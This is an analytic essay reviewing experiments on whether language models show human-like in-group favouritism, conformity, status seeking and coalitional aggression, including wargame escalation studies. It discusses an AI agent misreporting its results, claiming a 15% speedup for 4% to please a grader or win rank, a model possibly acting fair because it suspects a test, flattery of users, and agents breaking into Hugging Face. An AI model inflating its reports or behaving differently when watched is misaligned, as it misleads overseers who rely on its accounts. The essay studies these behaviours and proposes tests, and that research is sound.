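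The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt used when the agent could not keep any points. That prompt included the sentence "you receive nothing either way", and with it GPT-4.1-mini gave all ten points to one side in more than half of its decisions without a history. The share fell to 25% when Chen deleted the sentence, and to zero when the agent could keep points. Chen interprets this to mean that the model is more inclined to act out its group membership when it gives up nothing by doing so.

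Part of the fall from 6 points to 2, however, occurred because the agents gave away fewer points. Without a history, agents in the version where they could keep points kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten on average. An agent that keeps eight can favour its own side by at most 2 points, because it has only two to give. In one version of the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini kept about four points and had a label effect of about 2.6. If it had no preference without the label, it must have given roughly 4.3 points to its own side and 1.7 to the other. As a share of the points given away, the label effect probably fell less steeply than it did in points.

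History had the opposite pattern. It added little in the costless version, often because agents given only the label already gave nearly everything to their own group. In the costly version it added between about 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of the 15 models. Some of this increase is also arithmetic, since nearly all the models kept fewer points once they had a history and so gave more away. But the effect grew with the number of rounds, and it extended to strangers whom the agent knew only by their group label. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect from some smaller models, though nine stronger models showed it under every wording.

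### Histories with a script

A history of real play contains whatever the agents happened to do, so Chen replaced it with scripted histories. In the *polarised* script, each group favoured itself. In the *egalitarian* script, everyone split the points evenly. In a third script, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The agents then divided points between two familiar candidates. The labels were hidden, and the agents could keep points.

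After the egalitarian script, the agents' favouritism towards their own group was between 0.0 and 1.6 points on every OpenAI model. After the third script it was negative on all of them, from −0.8 to −9.0, meaning they gave more to the other group. Agents with a fixed loyalty to their own group should have favoured it after all three scripts. Chen concludes that the models conform to the behaviour they observe and have no fixed disposition to favour their own side. The reversal is also good evidence against recall, because a model recalling Tajfel's result would not favour the other group.

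| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | Live history effect, costly | F after polarised script | F after own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.55 | 4.76 | 6.42 | −6.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 8.96 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.61 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 | 7.21 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 5.74 | −5.91 |
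| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 | −3.23 |

Other results support this conclusion. When agents changed groups and then divided points between two strangers, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the stranger with the new group's label. After members of an agent's own group had mistreated it, a public reprimand from the rest of the group usually restored its attachment better than an apology did, as Chen would expect if agents take their cue from the group. Contrary to Chen's prediction, a winner who shared a prize with the group did not make agents more generous to the group as a whole, and changed only how they treated the winner. Chen's explanation, that agents learn a norm from repeated behaviour and not from a single act, is reasonable but came after the result.

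Live play alone would not reveal the difference in in-group bias between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In live play, Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Opus also showed almost no favouritism. After the polarised script, though, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points and Opus by only 0.8. Astra's fairness in live play had sustained itself because every copy began with an even split, saw the others do the same, and continued. Astra might well join in if a company put it into a team whose members already favoured their own office.

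Opus also responds to what it sees, but mostly in one direction. It moved 3.2 points towards the other group when its own group did so, almost four times as far as it moved towards its own group after the polarised script. Astra moved about equally far in both directions. Chen describes Opus as having a "built-in reluctance" to favour its own side. That is a disposition, although the opposite of in-group bias, so Opus is an exception to the claim that models have no fixed disposition. Post-training against discrimination might have produced it, or Opus might have suspected a test of fairness. A model trying to look fair would avoid favouring its own group but might still be generous to the other.

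Another problem for the claim is that most of the OpenAI models still favoured their own group by about 2 points when they had a label, a cost of giving and no history. They had seen nobody's behaviour, so they had nothing to conform to. The simplest explanation is that many models start with a weak bias towards their own group, and a few rounds of even splits are enough to override it. This bias is at best a marginal case under the conditions for an inherited disposition, because its size depends heavily on the cost of giving.

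Conformity is also hard to separate from repayment, as it was in Bristol. When members of an agent's group favour their own group, they are also generous to the agent, and when they favour the other group, they are stingy to the agent. An agent that only repaid generous individuals would therefore show the same reversal of favouritism that Chen observed. Chen tested this with another script, in which each group favoured itself but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy and the outsider generous. The eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured the candidate from their own group.

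Most models did more than repay others, since they favoured their own group by around 5 points even when the script showed only their own past choices and nothing that anyone had given them. Astra showed 0.2 points of favouritism in that condition and 5.0 after seeing only other agents' choices. Chen calls it a "pure conformist", but repayment explains these figures about as well. Chen could test which explanation is right by showing Astra a polarised history in which it had received nothing from anybody.

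### Could a readiness to conform be inherited?

If most of the favouritism comes from following others, the evolved trait that models share with people might be conformity rather than group loyalty. Human text is full of people going along with friends, colleagues or the crowd. The tendency also appears outside experiments. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, note that the agents that broke into Hugging Face called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and strongly pressured one another to follow the group's norms.

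Conformity could have at least three other sources. Pretraining teaches a model to continue patterns of every kind, including lists of numbers like Chen's log. Post-training rewards models for inferring from context what people want. Reinforcement learning can also produce group bias without any human text. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that started as blank slates and learned from images and rewards. They became biased between groups that differed only in colour, because they had more experience of one group and came to associate its appearance with reward. The paper also reports that positive experiences with the other group could overcome the bias, though the agents took longer to lose it than to acquire it.

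Soffer and colleagues' own experiment helps narrow the possibilities. They asked 12 open models questions with one correct answer, after showing them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. They counted how often a model switched from the answer it had given alone to the wrong one. Unlike most studies in this area, theirs included a neutral baseline, in which the participants had no group.

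| Who gave the wrong answer | Models that conformed | People that conformed (Abrams and colleagues, 1990) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with no group | 13.3% | 32% |
| The subject's own group | 16.7% | 58% |
| Another group | 7.6% | 8% |

The models' figures are averages over three ways of dividing the groups: by arbitrary colour, by AI or human, and by model family. With arbitrary colours alone, models conformed to their own group 16.4% of the time and to the other group 4.2% of the time. Human out-groups were an exception, as models followed them 11.8% of the time, which was not significantly below the baseline. That resembles the restraint towards humans that Wang and colleagues found, but the models may also have assumed that the baseline participants were human.

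The group labels affected how often the models conformed, in the same direction as they do for people. Copying a pattern can't fully explain this, because the seven wrong answers were the same whichever group gave them, and a model that only continued the pattern would have conformed equally often with each group.

The models differed from people in how they responded when one participant disagreed with the majority and gave the correct answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, a single ally like this cut human conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. If models had inherited human conformity as a whole, or had reproduced Asch's results from their training data, an ally should have reduced their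 conformity.

The tendency also isn't very stable. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, conformity to the neutral majority fell to 6.7%, and the differences between groups mostly became too small to detect. A small difference remained with the arbitrary colours. An assistant that normally reasons before it acts might therefore show little of this bias, at least on questions with a correct answer. Reasoning may help less with dividing bonuses, which has no correct answer.

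These experiments do not show that human text caused the conformity. Chen tested only finished models, and the three Claude models differ so much that later training could matter as much as pretraining. Researchers could first give scripted histories to base models and to the assistants made from them. They could also write a history with no people in it, such as a log of pumps that send more water to tanks of their own colour. If a base model continued that log as readily as it continued the polarised script, its conformity would need no social explanation.

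Removing partisan quarrels from the training data would not be enough, because a model could still learn to follow whoever is around it and would then pick up favouritism from colleagues' messages once deployed in a workplace. The best test of this would be to train pairs of models, one with and one without text about people following their groups, and give both the same scripted message histories.

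## Status seeking

People side with their groups against outsiders, and they also compete for rank within those groups. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference people give to someone who seems able to help them reach their goals.

People easily confuse status with power, approval and competence. Power is control over resources or punishments. A manager who got his job through an uncle has power over his staff, but they may obey him only because they have to. Approval is being liked, and most of us like some friends we don't look up to. Competence helps earn status, but others can judge only how competent someone seems, so a confident person with little skill may rise. Skilled people may also fail to rise if nobody expects to benefit from their skill. *Prestige and dominance-based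 hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found that rank in such groups was unrelated to knowledge of the task.

An AI system could pursue power or approval without pursuing status. For example, an agent that collects computing time gains power, which is useful for almost any goal, and a chatbot that agrees with everything its user says may gain only approval.

### Dominance and prestige

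*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes *dominance*, which is rank that someone takes by force or threats, from *prestige*, which is rank that others give freely. It explains prestige as a consequence of copying. Once people depended on learning skills from one another, they gained more by copying the best hunter than by copying the nearest one. Learners needed to spend time with him, so they flattered and deferred to him. Newcomers could then see whom everyone deferred to and start by copying that person.

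Researchers disagree about whether dominance works in human groups. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) had groups of strangers complete a task and then rate one another. Members who intimidated the others and members who shared their expertise both gained influence, but the groups liked only the experts.

*Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) found little support for the dominance route to status. In the study, 2,751 people in 14 countries rated how 240 characteristics, such as physical strength or charity work, affect a person's status. A separate group of 515 Americans rated what each characteristic revealed about someone's ability and willingness to help or harm others. Signs of helpfulness strongly predicted status, with standardised effects between 0.28 and 0.60. With those signs held constant, the ability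 to harm others had a small effect on men's status (0.11) and no clear effect on women's. Willingness to harm had no reliable effect for either sex.

Both results could be right, because influence and respect are different outcomes. A bully may get his way in a meeting while everyone there thinks less of him. *Dominance in humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich) reviews evidence that dominance still matters in human groups. If models learn both routes to status from text, a developer would need to look for both, since a filter that removed threats would leave boasting in place.

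### An evolved motive with local content

Some of the best evidence that status seeking evolved comes from the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon who live mainly by farming and foraging. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, men who could win fights had more children within marriage than other men their age. Men with prestige also had more children, and fewer of their children died. These findings link rank to reproduction today, as we would expect if selection favoured the pursuit of rank, but they don't show that men evolved a desire for it.

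Anderson and colleagues review research on prestige, but not dominance, and conclude that the desire for status is a fundamental motive. They found it across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, and people's health and happiness seemed to depend on how much others respected them. But they also point out that high status brings attention, influence and scarce resources in every society. People might therefore learn to want it without a specific adaptation for seeking it.

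What earns status varies from group to group. Athletic ability raises someone's rank in a sports team but does little for an engineer. Anderson and colleagues describe a university research group in which status depended largely on technical skill and not at all on income. Any evolved part of the desire for status must therefore be general enough to lead people to pursue whatever their own group admires.

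Some writers on AI alignment find status seeking encouraging because they think evolution did surprisingly well at making people pursue an abstract concept, and the pursuit survived an enormous change in their surroundings. These writers usually cite evolution as a training process that failed, because it selected people for reproduction and they invented contraception. Sexual attraction responds mostly to visible features and often persists when a man learns that a woman is infertile. Status has no comparable set of features, yet people recognise it in unfamiliar forms and plan whole careers around it.

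There are good objections to this. Selection was not aiming at status, and we count the result as a success only because we named the target afterwards. A developer has to choose the goal first and then get the system to pursue it. People may also have no single concept of status. A boy who wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and dreams of being a film star need not see any connection between the two. He might enjoy believing that other people like or admire him, and learn what produces that feeling.

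If this simpler account is right, an AI system might develop something like status seeking without copying it from anyone. Preference tuning also rewards a model for pleasing people, and the model could learn from those rewards what impresses them.

Another objection is that almost any behaviour can be explained as status seeking in hindsight. Working late can be explained as an attempt to win a promotion, and spending the evening with friends as an attempt to become popular. Researchers who test a model for status seeking should therefore decide in advance which choices would count as evidence of it.

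### Recognising status and deferring to it

A model can recognise status, defer to it or seek it, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A model that writes a convincing scene between a surgeon and a nervous student recognises status. It defers to status if it changes a correct answer because the user claims to be a professor, and it seeks status if it acts to raise its own rank. Recognition is only a capacity, and any model that predicts human writing well will probably have it.

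The thesis *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) tests deference by adapting an experiment that the sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues published in 1972. They paired men from the US Air Force who all held the same rank, but told each man that his partner's rank was different. Each man judged whether a pattern contained more black or more white, saw his partner's answer and then gave a final answer. The researchers' *expectation states theory* holds that people expect better judgment from those of higher rank, even on tasks unrelated to rank, and so predicts that men will give way more often to a partner they believe to be an officer.

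In Barkett's version, two separate copies of a model read the same film review and rated it from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The prompts then introduced each copy to its partner, showed it both ratings and let it revise its own. Barkett counted a copy as deferring if it moved its rating by more than 0.01 towards its partner's. The measure of hierarchy is:

asymmetry = P(second model defers) − P(first model defers)

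The results cover about 500 trials in each of six conditions, although the methods chapter gives the number as 50. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, and others combined it with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Pair | Labels | First model defers | Second model defers | Asymmetry (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 |
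| | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, then GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 |
| | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 |
| | None | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 |
| | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 |

When the two models were identical copies, the one labeled "junior trainee" deferred in 59% of trials and the one labeled "senior expert and team leader" in 24%. But when the weaker model had the senior label, the hierarchy did not reverse, and both models deferred about three-quarters of the time. Barkett concludes that differences in ability override status labels and suggests that the models have some implicit sense of which of them is more capable.

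The table gives reasons to doubt that ability drove deference. If it did, the stronger model should have deferred less than the weaker one when their labels were equal, but the rates were 75.7% and 77.9%. Both rates were also far higher than for identical copies, but that may be because mixed pairs disagreed more often and so had more chances to defer, whatever their abilities. A model can't move towards its partner's rating if the two already match, and copies of one model probably match more often than different models do.

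GPT-3.5 Turbo also deferred between 74% and 78% of the time under every label, so labels may not affect how often it defers. Barkett could test this by labeling one copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo senior and another junior. If both copies deferred equally often, the reversal failed because this model defers at about the same rate whatever the label, rather than because the labels conflicted with ability.

Even the clear result may reflect instruction-following more than respect for rank. In a pilot, the prompts described only the partners' credentials, and the asymmetry was 6 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.23). In the full experiment, the prompts specified whose judgment took precedence. Barkett accepts that this works as an instruction, and following an instruction about rank doesn't show that a model has a stable tendency of its own. Descriptions of Berger's work were probably also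 in the models' training data.

Both models were already small or old when Barkett finished the thesis in January 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Barkett warns about status-seeking AI, but neither copy in these trials had any way to become the senior one.

### Paying for rank

A direct test of seeking would let a model give up something it could otherwise use in exchange for a higher rank. Researchers could give an agent points to spend on completing a task and offer it a badge that costs some of them. The badge would bring no resources and no reward. The price the agent puts on rank would be:

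price of rank = points spent when others can see the badge − points spent when nobody can

The agent would have no assigned character. Experiments like this are hard to find. The closest is probably the shopping simulation in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers gave 50 agents, running on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, the life stories of people in Los Angeles. For five simulated days, the agents bought food, gadgets, clothes and accessories with limited money. In one condition they also went on a first date each day, where they learned one thing their partner was wearing and talked for 80 turns. Luxury goods made up about 35% of purchases with the dates and 21% without them. With invented brands the shares were 29% and 18%, so the agents' choices did not depend only on what the model had learned about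 brands like Rolex or Chanel. When the researchers stopped prices from rising, the share of luxury goods from real brands rose to 48%, which suggests that rising prices did not make them attractive.

These agents spent scarce money on visible luxuries, but the experiment doesn't show that the model seeks status. The agents were playing characters and were asked in their prompts what "a person like me" would do. They may also have bought watches because their dates had mentioned watches. Cross and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which each observed example makes the same choice more likely and status signalling is a learned convention. The agents could therefore have been conforming, like Chen's agents, which copied their group's way of dividing points. A further experiment could help separate these explanations by having dates talk just as warmly about something nobody else could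 see, such as a mattress. An agent that copies should buy the mattress too, while one that seeks status should prefer the watch.

Agents outside the laboratory have had a chance to compete for rank on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026. AI agents post, comment and vote there, and people can only watch. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month. For each agent they calculated:

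r = posts after its most upvoted post / all its posts

The paper treats a value above 0.5 as a sign that upvotes encouraged the agent to post more, and reports this pattern especially among popular agents.

But r can be high for other reasons. If an agent posts ten times and its first post happens to get the most votes, r is 0.9 even if the agent never looks at its votes. That may be common, because *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that accounts that joined Moltbook early got a disproportionate share of attention. An agent that wanted admiration should write more of whatever had earned it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tested whether agents adapted what they wrote to the upvotes and comments they had received, and found almost no effect.

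Moltbook has a steep hierarchy. *Let There Be Claws* measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same share and approaches 1 when one account has everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. But a hierarchy can form without any agent seeking rank, because the site promotes posts that already have votes. Upvotes may also mean little to the agents. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and posts received only 0.6% as many downvotes as upvotes.

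### Flattery and the wish to be liked

Models present themselves favourably. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt and Aadesh Salecha describe giving models a 100-question personality test. The models presented themselves as more extroverted, conscientious and agreeable, and less neurotic, when they answered many questions in one conversation than when they answered one at a time. Salecha compared this to meeting somebody average who, five questions later, is in the 90th percentile for extroversion. Telling the models that it was a personality test produced the shift from the start. Rewording the questions did not reduce the shift, and reversing the scale so that high scores were bad reduced it only a little.

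The finding is now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. Somewhat newer models also rated themselves favourably in Andric's study of altruism, but Andric did not test whether the ratings rose when a model recognised the questionnaire.

Eichstaedt suspects that the models' training data contained this behaviour and that training on human feedback then reinforced it. Either would explain the answers without assuming that the models want status. People like agreeable, conscientious characters, and the questionnaire didn't affect anyone's rank.

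It is also unclear whether a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is seeking status. Henrich and Gil-White argue that followers flatter people of higher rank, so a flattering chatbot behaves more like an admirer than a rival. People who want prestige often correct others to show what they know. Researchers could test for this difference with a prompt in which a user asks the model to confirm a mistaken claim about tax law, and which mentions that a panel of tax lawyers will read the reply and rank the advisers. A model that seeks the user's approval should agree, while one that seeks status among the lawyers should correct the mistake. An honest model would also correct it, so the test needs a version without the panel. A model would look like a status seeker only if it corrected the user more often with the panel than without it.

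### An agent that overstates its results

Overstatement is a harder case, because it can win respect, approval and reward at once. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up its payroll software. The agent makes the software 4% faster, but it claims 15% in its report. Other agents and the staff read the report, and an automatic grader scores it.

A human engineer who did this might want a reputation. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* describes an experiment in which prestige generally tracked skill, but several unskilled people gained a lot of prestige when participants had little information about results. An agent whose readers can't check its figures is in a similar position to those people. But reinforcement learning can also teach a model to please its grader, and a grader that can't measure the speed itself will give 15% a better score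 than 4%. The agent may also have miscalculated.

The company could begin by changing what the grader sees. If the grader measures the software directly and never reads the report, exaggeration no longer earns reward, though it may still impress colleagues. A reward-seeking agent that knows this should report 4%, while a status-seeking agent should go on claiming 15%. If only the grader reads the report and nobody learns who wrote it, the status-seeking agent should report 4% and the reward-seeking agent should claim 15%.

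In a stricter version, the grader could deduct points for every exaggerated figure while the staff, who don't see the deductions, rank the agents by their reports. An agent that kept exaggerating would lose reward but gain rank, which would be much better evidence of status seeking than the original report.

Rank also depends on how others perform, so a status seeker should exaggerate more when a rival agent reports 12% than when it reports 2%. It might also play down the rival's work or claim credit for it. A reward seeker has no reason to do any of this if its score depends only on its own software.

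If none of these changes made a difference, the exaggeration would probably be a habit. Training may have rewarded inflated reports so often that the agent writes them even when they bring no reward, or the agent may have learned the style from press releases. Training models with and without the press releases would help distinguish these explanations.

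## Coalitional aggression

People who compete for rank within a group may still fight together against another group. Such aggression is coalitional only if they act jointly and aim the harm at the other group or its members. Some Harbour supporters who agree to wait for the coaches carrying Vale supporters and attack whoever gets off meet both conditions. A Harbour supporter who punches a Vale supporter over a spilled drink does not, because he acts alone and for a private reason.

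People who favour their own group can also hurt outsiders without wanting to attack them. In *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, Houf and Schwieren (2026) had 376 students privately roll a die and allocate tokens by a rule that nobody could enforce. The students broke the rule to help their own group, and the out-group lost tokens because one group's gain was another's loss. Houf and Schwieren also cite experimental evidence that favouritism can grow without an increase in hostility.

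Cooperation can also do harm as a side effect. If the crews of a fishing village plan their trips together and catch so much that the next village goes hungry, they have jointly harmed their neighbours. But this is not coalitional aggression, because the crews would be just as content if the neighbours found fish elsewhere.

### Recruiting fighters and punishing free riders

According to *Why war is a man's game*, chimpanzees, spotted hyenas, wolves and lions are the only vertebrates besides humans that researchers have seen regularly engage in lethal conflict between groups of their own species. In a 1988 paper on the evolution of war, Tooby and Cosmides attributed the rarity of such conflict to the difficulty of cooperation, since an attack needs several participants and each would be safer at home.

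Suppose that ten men are considering a raid with an 80% chance of success. Success would bring in 100 units of food, which they would split equally, and taking part costs each man 5 units in effort and risk. Each man can expect

0.8 × 100/10 − 5 = 3 units

so the raid is worthwhile for all of them. But if one man stays at home, the chance of success may fall only to 78%. If he still gets his share, he can expect 7.8 units at no cost. Every man has the same reason to stay at home, so the raid may never happen.

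The others can solve this problem by denying a share to anyone who stays behind, or by punishing him. Tooby and Cosmides expect selection to have given people mental mechanisms for doing so. They predict that people are good at recruiting allies, judging whether their side is strong enough to win, and remembering who took which risks, so that those who risked more receive more. They also predict that people resent free riders, who take the benefits without contributing. A raid can still be worth joining when some men will die. If nobody knows in advance who will die, and the survivors take the dead men's shares, the average return per man who set out stays the same.

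*The Male Warrior Hypothesis* applies this reasoning to differences between the sexes. The hypothesis is that people, and men in particular, may have evolved mechanisms for forming coalitions to attack other groups, ultimately to gain or protect "reproductive resources". The usual argument is that a victorious man could have many more children by gaining mates, while a woman could not. In 2007 Mark Van Vugt and his colleagues found that male students contributed more to their group when it was competing with other groups, whereas competition made little difference to women's contributions. This fits the hypothesis, but contributing money in a laboratory is very different from joining a raid.

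*Why war is a man's game* also questions whether the usual argument is needed. In its mathematical model, war can become exclusively male without any prior difference between the sexes, because men compete with men to reproduce and women compete with women. An AI system has no sex, so the question for developers is whether it learns to recruit, attack and punish as coalitions do, regardless of whether the fighters in its training text are men or women.

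### Parochial altruism

The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed a different explanation in 2007, in which fighting can spread even though the fighter loses more than he gains. They simulated people who could inherit either or both of two traits, altruism and parochialism. Altruists help their own group at a loss to themselves. Parochial people are hostile to outsiders, so they lose the benefits of trading with them. Only people with both traits, called parochial altruists, fight for their group.

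1. Parochial altruists do worse than others in their own group, because they pay for helping, miss out on trade and sometimes die in battle.
2. Without war, they therefore become less common in every group.
3. Groups with many of them get into more wars and win more of them.
4. The winners settle the losers' land with their own descendants, which can make parochial altruists more common overall.

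A made-up example shows how parochial altruism can spread through war even when it gets some parochial altruists killed. Two groups have 100 members each. Parochial altruists make up 50% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 30% overall. The groups fight, and five of the first group's parochial altruists die. The remaining 45 are 47% of its 95 survivors, down from 50%. But the first group wins, drives out the second and fills both territories with its descendants. If children resemble their parents, parochial altruists now make up 47% of the whole population, up from 30%.

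Choi and Bowles found that neither altruism toward one's own group nor hostility to outsiders could spread alone, but the two could spread together under conditions they considered likely for people at the end of the last ice age. Their simulated populations tended to settle either into frequent war, with many parochial altruists, who had both traits, or into peace, with many tolerant people who did little to help one another.

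This result depends on groups remaining different from one another, and migration and marriage between groups make them more alike. Tooby and Cosmides's theory predicts that people will join an attack when they expect to win and to receive a fair share, while Choi and Bowles's theory predicts that some people will join even when they can expect to lose by it.

### How common was war before farming?

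Choi and Bowles's model works only if wars were frequent and deadly. In 2009 Bowles estimated from ancient graves and records of recent foragers that war caused about 14% of deaths, which would be enough. One of the best-known sites is Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, a cemetery more than 13,000 years old. Researchers who re-examined its 61 skeletons reported in 2021 that 41 had injuries. Some had both healed and unhealed wounds, which points to repeated attacks over many years. *The Male Warrior Hypothesis* goes further, citing archaeological evidence and comparisons with other species to argue that groups have fought since the beginning of the human lineage.

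Other evidence suggests that war was less common. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined records of 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers. Lone killers committed more than half of them, and most had causes such as personal quarrels, family disputes or accidents. One society, the Tiwi of Australia, accounted for nearly half of the killings. The comparison with chimpanzees is also inconclusive, because bonobos are just as closely related to us and researchers have not seen them carry out lethal raids.

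Both sides have weak data. Few graves survive from before farming, and a cemetery with many wounded skeletons attracts more attention than one with none. Recent foragers may have fought more than their ancestors because farmers and colonists took their land, or less because governments stopped them. The sides also disagree about what counts as war. If three brothers kill a man from another band in revenge for a murder, one researcher may record a war death and another a family feud.

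The evidence shows that some foragers attacked in groups, but it does not show that they did so often enough for Choi and Bowles's model to work everywhere. This uncertainty affects the explanation of human behaviour more than what a language model could learn. Writing began in farming societies that had armies, so the training text contains many accounts of war, even if earlier foragers were peaceful.

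### Models in charge of countries

Researchers have mostly tested language models for coalitional aggression by having them run countries in simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated conflicts between invented nations, in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies used models that are now long out of date.

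In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then independently chose an action, which did not have to match it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude reached tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

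No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, though the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

These games are weak evidence that the models tend towards coalitional aggression. The models were playing leaders with assigned personalities, in a contest that one side was trying to win. Each country was also a single model, so no model had to recruit allies, share the burdens or deal with free riders. The experiment therefore tested aggression on behalf of a group, but not how a coalition forms.

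In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 scenarios, presented in many versions, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about a crisis or conflict, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and some of the apparent difference in its behaviour is arithmetic. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If a model independently chose nuclear use on 2% of turns, it would do so at least once in

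1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

of games of that length. This is still well below 64%. Much of the remaining difference could come from having an opponent who keeps escalating, since Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision each time.

The advice was also less stable than an inherited disposition should be. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each crisis question five times, with the options in a different order each time, its answer stayed the same for only 43% of questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

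The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. They recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers for North Korea and in about 10% for the United States. In a small sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The answers may therefore reflect what the models learned about each country in training. Jensen and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, because developers do not disclose how they trained the models.

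### Threat and hostility in a simulated town

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, came closer to everyday conflict between groups. They put 25 agents in a virtual town for three simulated days. All the agents ran on Mistral Small, but each had its own personality and occupation. The researchers divided them into two arbitrarily labelled groups and repeatedly inserted beliefs into their perceptions and memories. Some agents received statements that the other group threatened their safety and resources (a material threat), and others that it threatened their values and traditions (a symbolic threat). The rest received either both kinds of statement or denials of both.

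The researchers ran each of the four conditions ten times and estimated how the threats affected the hourly rate of hostile actions towards the other group. With M for material threat and S for symbolic threat, the relevant part of their statistical model is:

log(hostile action rate) = … + 0.33M + 0.16S − 0.15MS

Material threat had about twice the effect of symbolic threat. When agents already perceived a material threat, adding a symbolic one made almost no difference. Symbolic threat worked almost entirely by increasing in-group bias, while material threat also had a direct effect. Peaceful contact between the groups predicted less hostility in the following hour, but hateful language did not predict more hostility.

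Abdurahman and colleagues then looked inside the model. They recorded its activations as it read short passages about each kind of threat and about similar situations without a threat. Subtracting the average activations for the second set from those for the first gave a pattern for each threat. The two patterns were distinct, and the beliefs inserted in the town activated the matching ones. The researchers derived a hostility pattern, v, in a similar way from hostile and peaceful responses that the model wrote on instruction. They then steered the model by changing its activations, h, as it described new encounters with the other group:

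h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. On a five-point scale, the average hostility of its responses rose from 1.63 to 4.44. Subtracting the pattern lowered it to 1.40.

This shows that the model represents threat and hostility separately and that its hostility pattern helps control what it writes. But a model needs such patterns to write a convincing story about a feud. Although they are evidence of a capacity for hostility, the responses were mostly mild without steering.

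Steering the model towards symbolic threat increased hostility slightly more than steering it towards material threat (standardised effects of 0.78 and 0.55), whereas material threat had the larger effect in the town. The internal patterns therefore do not fully explain the agents' behaviour.

The behaviour in the town mainly shows how the model simulates frightened people. A typical inserted belief was "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", so the agents were acting on feelings the researchers had assigned to them. Because the comparison condition explicitly denied any threat, the experiment can't show how hostile the agents would have been with group labels alone. The researchers counted hostile actions by individual agents, so the main results concern out-group hostility rather than joint attacks.

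The researchers used Mistral Small because, in preliminary tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 refused to produce hostile behaviour or suppressed it completely. Post-training may explain this difference, but the models also differ in other ways.

### Agents that can steal food

*TerraLingua* (2026) gave agents something to fight over without telling them they felt threatened. Each simulation started with twenty agents, all running on a DeepSeek model, on a grid with food. They lost energy over time and died when it ran out. They could give energy to other agents, take it from them, have offspring and leave notes for others. Most conditions also assigned personality traits, including dominance, partly to offset the models' usual cooperativeness.

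Claude models read the logs and labelled what the agents did. Conflict, killing, deception and territorial claims were rare in every condition, while sharing energy was common. The most aggressive condition, in which agents couldn't see one another's notes, had only about 12 labels for sustained aggression per 100 agents.

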